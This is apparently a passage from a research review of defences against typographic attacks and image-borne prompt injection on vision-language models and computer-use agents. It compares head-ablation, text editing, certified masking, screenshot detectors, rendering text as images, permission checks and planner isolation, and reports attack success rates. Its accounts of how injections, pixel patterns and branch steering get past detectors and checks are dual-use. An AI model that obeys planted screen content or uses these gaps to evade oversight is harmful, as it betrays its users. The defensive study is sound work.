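In July 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues sampled random directions in each head's output and measured whether words or other parts of the picture drove activity along them (*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*). The search needed 1,280 images and took less than a minute on one processor. In November 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues trained a dictionary of features for each head (*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*). They also tested a version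 that switches a head off only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on pictures without text.

The table gives average accuracy for five CLIP models. The first two columns use photos of objects with misleading sticky notes.

| Method | RTA-100 (1,000 photos) | PAINT (110 photos) | Clean photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.1% | 55.1% | 81.5% |
| Dyslexify, as first reported | 68.5% | 72.2% | 81.0% |
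| July 2026, random directions | 71.7% | 74.7% | 81.0% |
| November 2026, text-attribution score, always off | 70.8% | 71.6% | 81.1% |
| November 2026, text-attribution score, off when unusually active | 69.4% | 70.5% | 81.2% |

The newer methods are only slightly better than Dyslexify, and the November method does no better than the July one on these photos. A gap of 3 points on PAINT amounts to about three photos per model. The newer methods have a clearer advantage in needing fewer labelled images. Switching heads off only when they are unusually active also helped on the largest model. It reduced the loss on clean photos from 2.9 points to 0.4 for one version of the November method.

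The July paper also applied its method to seven VLMs from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. Average accuracy on questions about images with misleading text rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points. Qwen3-VL-8B went from 70.1% to 71.7%. These gains are tiny compared with the roughly 17 and 20 points the same method added for CLIP on the two sets of sticky-note photos, though the paper's abstract calls the VLM gains substantial. The words presumably still reach the language model through other heads and tokens. Switching off more heads might stop them, but the model would then read less of everything else.

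### Editing the text in the picture

An appendix to *Dyslexify* compares the defence with a much simpler one, in which software finds the text in a picture and blurs it before the model sees it. On photos with digitally added words, the five models averaged 52.3% accuracy without a defence, 72.4% with Dyslexify and 76.8% with blurring. Blurring changed accuracy on clean photos by at most 0.3 percentage points.

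Knowing where the words were in the picture helped more than knowing which parts of the model carried information about them. Hufe and colleagues reply that blurring adds work for every image and does not help explain the model, whereas they change the model only once. Both points are fair, but neither makes their defence stronger. However, blurring works only on text that the software finds, so it might miss very faint text.

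Lu and colleagues found that planted text misleads models mainly through its meaning. Their defence, QuISE, builds on this finding and edits text more selectively. The protected model first reads the words in the picture and picks out those that might affect its answer to the user's question. Separate software locates them. QuISE then makes two copies of the picture, replacing the selected words in each with a different text unrelated to the question or the scene. If the model gives the same valid answer for both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the model's answer for the original picture.

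None of this requires access to the model's weights, so it also works with closed models. The table shows accuracy on 8,558 pictures with misleading text. The rival defence is an instruction to the model to check for suspicious text or logos before it answers.

| Model | No defence | Asked to check | QuISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 52.0% | 78.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8% | 46.2% | 73.3% |
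| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 45.2% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 71.9% | 85.8% |

QuISE corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors caused by the planted text, and spoiled only 0.5% to 1.1% of the answers that were right despite the attack. These gains are much larger than those from switching off attention heads in VLMs, although the two methods were tested on different pictures. Harder text still caused many errors with QuISE in place. On the set where a model writes misleading text for each picture, QuISE raised InternVL3.5's accuracy from 4.5% to only 39.2%.

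The low harm rate applies to pictures with planted text, where the right answer doesn't depend on that text. On pictures without planted text, where the user wants the model to read the text, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its usual performance. The loss must come from cases where both edited copies led to the same wrong answer, because QuISE otherwise keeps the original answer. The agreement rule still helped a lot, since the model kept just 40% with only one edited copy. Adding a third copy and requiring all three answers to agree raised the figure from about 80% to 83%.

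### Agents have to read

Losing a fifth of its reading performance is a large loss for an agent, because it has to read button labels, file names and prices at every step. One misread label can make a long task fail.

Intervening only when a head is unusually active works well on ordinary photos but doesn't solve this problem. Liu, Ye and colleagues set the activity threshold using pictures without text. Almost every screenshot is full of text, so the heads would probably exceed the threshold all the time. The defence would then suppress the label on a "Save" button along with the injected command.

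QuISE at least selects words that are relevant to the current question, but many legitimate words on a screen are relevant too. It also relies on the model under attack to make the selection. Its test pictures all contained false evidence instead of commands, and they came from existing collections, so nobody had designed them to get past QuISE. A planted command might evade the selection step or interfere with it.

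Locating text more precisely won't remove this conflict, because the agent reads both the hostile sentence and the button label as text. To tell them apart, a defender needs to know where each came from or what the user wanted.

### What a bounded region lets a defender prove

All the results so far come from experiments, and a better attack could overturn them. A certified defence comes with a proof that, on a given test image, no content in a region of limited size can change the answer. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) provides such proofs for image classifiers. It uses no map of the model's internals and doesn't require the location of the attacker's region. The basic version assumes only that there is one square region with a known size limit.

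The defence blanks out part of the image with square masks and needs a set in which at least one mask covers the attacker's region, wherever it lies. If the region is at most $p$ pixels wide and the mask moves $s$ pixels at a time, *PatchCURE* (2023) gives the smallest mask width that guarantees this:

$$m = p + s - 1$$

In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, a square region that covers 2% of the image is about 32 pixels wide. A square mask 64 pixels wide that moves in steps of 33 pixels has six positions across and six down, and at least one of those 36 positions covers the whole region.

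In the first round, the classifier labels 36 copies of the picture, each with a different mask. If the picture is clean, the labels usually all agree, and the defence returns that label. Suppose an attacker's region makes the classifier label a photo of a dog "cat". Most copies get the label "cat", but the copy whose mask hides the region gets "dog". Another copy might get "fox", perhaps because its mask hides the dog's ears.

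In the second round, the defence settles the disagreement by taking each copy with a minority label and applying all the masks again on top of the first one. The "dog" copy no longer contains any of the attacker's pixels, so its label stays the same under every second mask, and the defence accepts it. The "fox" copy still contains those pixels, so its label changes when a second mask hides them, and the defence rejects "fox". If every minority label fails this test, the defence uses the majority label.

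This procedure always gives the right label $y$ for an image $x$ if the classifier $F$ labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks:

$$F(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for all } m_0, m_1 \in \mathcal{M}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of masks, and $\odot$ means applying a mask to the image. If this condition holds, the copy that hides the attacker's region gets the label $y$ and keeps it throughout the second round. A wrong minority label is rejected because one of the second masks hides the region and changes the label to $y$. The argument doesn't depend on what the region contains, so it also holds for adaptive attackers who know the model and the defence completely.

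On ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 kinds of object, the defended classifier was right on 83.9% of clean images. For 62.1% of the images, the proof covered every possible square region of 2% of the pixels. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) notes that the second figure is a lower bound on accuracy under such attacks, so real attackers may do less damage. Checking the condition requires the correct label, so the 62.1% estimates the system's overall reliability, but the check can't certify a new picture from a user.

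Most earlier certified defences used models in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image. This limits how many features an attacker's region can affect, but it also gives the model less context, and the best of these defences correctly classified only about 55% of clean ImageNet images. Removing a few tokens after the encoder, as Gradient Token Masking does, gives no comparable guarantee because the encoders in today's VLMs mix information across the whole image.

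PatchCleanser is also harder to use on screens. The wallpaper region in the Malicious Image Patches experiments covered about 14% of the screenshot, while PatchCleanser's main test allowed for patches covering about 2% of the image. Two masks the size of the wallpaper region could hide more than a quarter of the screen, quite possibly including the button the agent needs. The agent would also have to process dozens of masked copies of the screenshot at every step.

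Free-form outputs are also harder to compare than labels from a fixed list, which either match or don't. A VLM might describe the same dog in different words for each masked copy of a picture, and hiding part of the picture can change what an accurate description should contain. Comparing the agent's actions instead of its words would help with the varied wording, but the correct action may still change when a mask covers the button the agent needs. The condition for the proof would then fail even without an attacker.

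*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to classifiers that give one picture several labels, but the labels still come from a fixed list. No comparable proof seems to exist yet for a VLM's free-form answers. A narrower guarantee might be more realistic for agents, such as a proof that no region of a given size can make an agent delete a file. Hiding part of an unaltered screen will often change which button an agent clicks but should rarely make it delete a file, so the condition for the proof would be easier to meet. None of these papers tests that idea.

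## Protection that does not depend on finding the region

PatchCleanser works without locating the attacker's region, but it needs a limit on the region's size and has to hide large parts of the picture. Other defences have neither requirement. Some try to detect suspicious images before the agent acts on them, some make the model less likely to follow instructions in images, and others limit what the agent can do once an attack has succeeded.

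Each of these defenses still protects something if the other two fail. If the model obeys commands in images and the agent has unlimited permissions, a detector still keeps out whatever it flags, but nothing stops the images it misses. A model that doesn't obey commands in images ignores the planted commands that a detector misses. However, it can still act on a false price, and it may offer little resistance to a pixel pattern, which contains nothing that looks like a command. Limits on the agent's actions are designed for the case where the attacker already controls the model's output. They work equally well against text, QR codes and pixel patterns, but they can't prevent harm from actions that the user has permitted.

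### Recognising a suspicious screenshot

*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that checks each screenshot before it reaches the agent. The detector combines a visual signal with a textual one and needs no access to the agent's model, the page's code or the user's request.

The visual signal measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the screenshot. At each pixel $(i,j)$ of screenshot $x$, the gradient $\nabla x_{i,j}$ describes how quickly the brightness changes, and the detector computes the variance of the gradients' lengths:

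$$\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla x_{i,j}\|^2\right] - \left(\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla x_{i,j}\|\right]\right)^2$$

Busy pages with photos and small print get higher values than plain ones. Du and colleagues report that pages with injections tend to have low values, and they flag anything below 4,450, a threshold that should flag about 5% of ordinary images. Their two ordinary examples have values around 17,000, and their two malicious ones have values of 457 and 2,672. A faint pattern or a small pop-up would rarely lower the value that much, so the malicious pages may have been plainer to begin with.

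For the textual signal, the detector inverts the near-white areas in a copy of the screenshot to bring out pale text on a pale background. It runs text recognition on both the original and the copy, then searches the results for wording meant to trigger an action, such as requests for passwords, invitations to follow a link or orders to override the user's task.

On 2,185 malicious images from eight kinds of attack, SnapGuard caught 66% on average. It gave false alarms on 4% of ordinary pictures and 14% of ordinary screenshots, or 9% on average. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.75. GPT-4o, prompted to look for injections, scored 0.71 and took 14.50 seconds per image, compared with 1.81 for SnapGuard.

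The averages hide large differences between attacks. The table also includes PromptArmor, the best of five text filters in the study. These filters received only the text that a text-recognition model transcribed from each image.

| Images | SnapGuard | GPT-4o | PromptArmor, from transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups | 70% | 84% | 0% |
| VPI-Bench pages, browser-use | 82% | 89% | 76% |
| VPI-Bench pages, computer-use | 81% | 93% | 78% |
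| Pixel pattern across a web page (WebInject) | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered product picture, alone | 75% | 4% | 0% |
| Altered product picture, in a screenshot | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary pictures (false alarms) | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary screenshots (false alarms) | 14% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o did at least as well as SnapGuard on every kind of written instruction, and its false-alarm rate rounded to 0%. SnapGuard's average is higher only because it did better on attacks that alter pixels. But when the altered picture was part of a screenshot, SnapGuard flagged 13% of cases, about the same as its false-alarm rate on ordinary screenshots, so its alarms did not help detect this attack. This is probably in part because its visual signal is a single number for the whole screen, which a small region barely changes.

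A false-alarm rate of 14% is also high for an agent that takes a new screenshot at every step. If the alarms were independent, 78% of ten-step tasks would trigger at least one false alarm. The true figure is probably lower because consecutive screenshots resemble each other, but someone would still have to handle many interruptions.

Text filters miss computed patterns because the patterns contain no words, so the transcript of the altered page is essentially the same as the original's. None of the five filters caught more than 1% of the WebInject patterns.

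Filters applied to image transcripts also missed at least 92% of the pop-ups, even though people can read them. These filters mostly check for explicit commands, and an invitation to click a button looks like ordinary web text once transcribed. Transcribing an image took 79 seconds on average with the text-recognition model used here, though SnapGuard's simpler text recognition took under two seconds.

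Without the visual signal, SnapGuard's average detection rate falls from 66% to 49%, and its false-alarm rate from 9% to 5%. Du and colleagues found that random noise didn't reduce its accuracy, but random noise isn't designed to evade the detector, and their main experiments don't include an attacker who knows how it works.

### Turning text into pictures

A model can process a planted command without following it. Developers train models to do this, but *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that needs no training. The defence converts all untrusted text into images, even though images can carry injections too.

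The idea rests on an experiment with harmless instructions. The researchers gave six models pairs of conflicting instructions, one typed and the other shown in an image, such as "answer in French" and "answer in German". The models followed either kind almost every time when it was given alone. When the two conflicted, they followed the typed instruction more often, by a factor of 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 300 for Kimi-K2.6.

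The defence, called Pictionary, replaces the output of every tool with a picture of the same words in black on white. The user's request and the system prompt stay as text. The model can still read an email or a web page, but an order planted there now carries less weight than the typed instructions. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that jailbreaks work less well as pictures on GPT-4o and Claude, which is consistent with this.

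The defence therefore moves attackers from text, where injections work best, to images, where they work less well. It doesn't affect attackers who were already using images, and Zhang, Baroian and colleagues state that it offers no protection for screenshots or scanned documents. If a browser agent reads a page's code as well as its pixels, the defence could help against injections in the code but not against those in the pixels.

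They tested the defence on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which agents use tools for banking, email, travel and chat. One test used seven fixed attack wordings. Another, limited to banking tasks, pooled the attacks found by two automated attackers and by seven human experts who worked for 144 hours in total. They counted a case as a success for the attacker if any attack in the pool worked. The automated attackers had optimised some of their attacks against the defence itself.

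| Model | Fixed attacks: text | Fixed attacks: image | Pooled attacks: text | Pooled attacks: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 7.7% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 49.2% | 100.0% | 97.8% |

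Fixed attacks can make a model look much safer than it is. With undefended text, they succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 1.5% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded 97.6% of the time. The defence cut the adaptive rate to 9.5%. It did very little for the two strongest models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Their percentages are consistent with 42 cases, which would mean that each model improved by a single case. Flash Lite remained almost completely open to attack.

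A smaller comparison on another test used three attack wordings found by an automated attacker. PromptLocate, which tries to find and delete injected passages, left the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 mini unchanged at 82.1%. A filter that rewrites documents lowered it to 32.1%, and rendering lowered it to 3.6%. The wordings were not optimised against each defence separately, so the ranking could change with adaptive attacks.

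Rendering text as images can reduce performance on ordinary tasks. On customer-service tasks, three models lost 0.9 to 2.1 points. On programming tasks, Kimi-K2.6 lost nothing, but GPT-5.4 mini lost 10 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 9, probably because one misread character can ruin a code edit. Providers also charge more for images than for the same words as text, although total cost never more than doubled in these tests.

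Zhang, Baroian and colleagues think models follow injected instructions more readily in text than in images because developers mostly use text to train them to follow instructions. Results from Qwen3.5-9B fit this explanation. Instruction training raised the success rate of injections from 2.4% to 69.0% in text, but only from 0% to 4.8% in images. InternVL3.5-38B fits poorly, because its rates were already 50.0% for text and 2.4% for images before any instruction training. Most of its gap must therefore have another source.

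In a second, more persuasive experiment, the researchers trained three open models on harmless instructions presented as images. The success rate of injections in images then rose by 13 to 19 percentage points, although the training data contained no attacks. Developers who train agents to operate a computer from screenshots may be unintentionally weakening the same protection. They can train against injections at the same time, and in the *Repeat-After-Me* trial even a warning in the system prompt helped some models considerably.

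### Limiting what a diverted agent can do

Permission checks run in ordinary software outside the model. Before an action takes effect, the software compares it with what the user may do and what the task requires. The software never processes the image, so the image can't alter how it checks the action. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends giving an agent only the tools its task needs and checking every tool call against the user's authorisation. For example, an agent that can read a calendar but has no tool for sending email can't email the calendar to anyone.

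This is harder with agents that use a mouse and keyboard. Unlike a tool call, a click doesn't name the action it performs. It is only a pair of coordinates, and the operating system treats it as coming from the logged-in user. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that some deployed agents can send messages, delete files, make payments and enter passwords, and that a planning error is much harder to contain where runtime checks are weak.

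Even good checks leave some attacks possible. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software that controls which capabilities an agent has, and lists what an injection can still do under that control: change the agent's plan, waste its budget, or cause a harmful action that the task's policy allows. For instance, if the user has asked an agent to reply to emails, the permission to send email also covers a reply that the attacker wants.

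Requiring confirmation narrows that gap. TechRepublic recommends requiring human approval for payments, use of credentials, data exports, changes to access rights and destructive operations. The approval request needs to come from software that the web page can't imitate and show the real recipient or amount instead of the agent's summary, which the attacker may have influenced. Requests also have to be rare enough for people to read them; nearly everyone in the small-print experiment accepted the malicious policy.

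A sandbox limits what an agent can reach by running it in a virtual machine or container that holds only the files and accounts for its task. A program that exhausts the memory then crashes a disposable machine instead of the user's. But a sandbox doesn't protect what the user puts inside it, such as the payment method and account that an agent needs to book flights. It also doesn't protect data that the agent legitimately sends to an outside service.

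Most attacks in *AgentHijack* that produced the attacker's text still did no damage, but often only because the agents were not capable enough to carry them out. Checks and sandboxes add a deliberate barrier between the attacker's text and the damage, and this barrier won't disappear as agents become more capable.

Another option is a checker, usually a second model, that receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action but not the image. If the user asked the agent to install a program and the agent is about to copy a private key, the mismatch is obvious without the image. A pixel pattern can't affect the checker directly, and planted words can reach it only if the agent copies them into its action.

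The checker has no access to context. A click at (700, 400) could press "Cancel" or "Delete all", and the checker can judge it only with a description of what is at that spot. That description must come from the page, which a stranger may have written, or from the model, which may be under attack. False evidence also gets past the checker easily. If the user asks for a cheap kettle and a misleading picture makes the agent choose the wrong one, the proposed purchase still matches the request.

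### Planning without the stranger's content

A stricter design keeps untrusted content away from the model that decides what to do. That model plans using only trusted information, while a second model reads the untrusted content and answers questions about it but cannot act. A planted command can therefore reach only the second model, whether it appears in the image as words, a QR code or a computed pattern.

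Computer-use agents are difficult to protect because they normally have to look at the screen to know their next step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) addresses this by having the planner write a complete plan in advance, with branches for each situation it expects. What appears on the screen can determine which branch the agent takes but can't add a new one. On OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models and improved the performance of smaller open models by up to 19%.

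That paper also describes an attack that remains possible, which it calls branch steering. Misleading content on the screen can make the second model report something false, and the agent then takes a branch that suits the attacker, such as one that leads to a malicious website. This is another case of false evidence, because the planner does not follow any command from the screen.

Fixing the whole plan in advance works poorly because interfaces change unexpectedly. *Secure-CUA* (2026) therefore plans one step at a time. At each step, before any untrusted content comes in, the planner writes a small program that specifies the action and the information it depends on. For example, the program might read the price in a listing and buy the item only if it is below a certain amount. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, ensures that this information can affect the action only as the program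 specifies. The agent then locates the right button on a partly masked screenshot. The next step gets a new program, so the agent can adapt as the screen changes.

Across 400 web tasks, three frontier models and five repetitions, *Secure-CUA* completed 53.55% of tasks, compared with 55.12% for an undefended agent. A version of the design that plans everything in advance completed 13.17%, about 24% of the undefended rate. The earlier paper reported up to 57%, but on different tasks.

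These runs contained no attacks, so they show only that the agent stays useful. The case for its security rests on a proof that untrusted content can influence actions only as the program permits. The proof covers an idealised version of the system in which the software that enforces the rules works correctly. A mask that left part of an untrusted image visible would violate that assumption.

Masking of this kind requires software to identify who wrote each part of the screen, which is a different problem from detecting an attack. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) uses a list of trusted websites and email contacts that the user writes once. The planner receives only the trusted content on the screen. When it needs something from an untrusted source, it gets a placeholder that it can pass along without access to the content. The design assumes that nobody has taken over a trusted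 source, and it treats files from the internet as untrusted. However, a page on a trusted site can contain a stranger's review or advertisement, so a list of sites alone can't separate all trusted content from untrusted content.

### What developers report

Anthropic and OpenAI publish injection results for their own models, and Anthropic has given the most detail on how much its added safeguards contribute. Anthropic reports that in browser tests where an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment, 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% succeeded with improved safeguards. The success rate with an older set of safeguards was 7.6%.

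Computer use was harder to protect than coding. In early 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, according to VentureBeat, while in a coding environment no attack on the same model succeeded, even after 200 attempts. Within 200 attempts on the graphical interface, at least one attack succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, attacks would have succeeded in nearly all scenarios within 30 attempts, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others.

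Newer models do far better. In computer use, single attacks on Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 0.43% of the time, according to the summary *Prompt Injection Robustness*. Claude Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though a sample that size means its true failure rate could still be nearly 3%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

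Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection evaluation in the card. Those agent tests left out the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products. However, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness to direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection. The indirect score is the relevant one for content from strangers, and it corresponds to about one failure in 35. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra describes that model as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores can't be used to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's because each company chooses its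 own attacks and scoring. As of December 2026, Google doesn't appear to have published comparable rates for Gemini 4.

None of these figures measures injection through images separately. Anthropic divides its results into coding, computer use and browser use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers vision under model safety and prompt injection under robustness, and has no separate heading for injection through images. The company's October update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also covers vision and prompt injection separately. Computer-use tests send the model screenshots, so a low rate there is some evidence that the model resists readable commands on a screen. It is little evidence that the model resists pixel patterns, unless the testers included them. The developers are best placed to test pixel patterns because they have the model's weights, which an attacker would need to compute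 the pattern.
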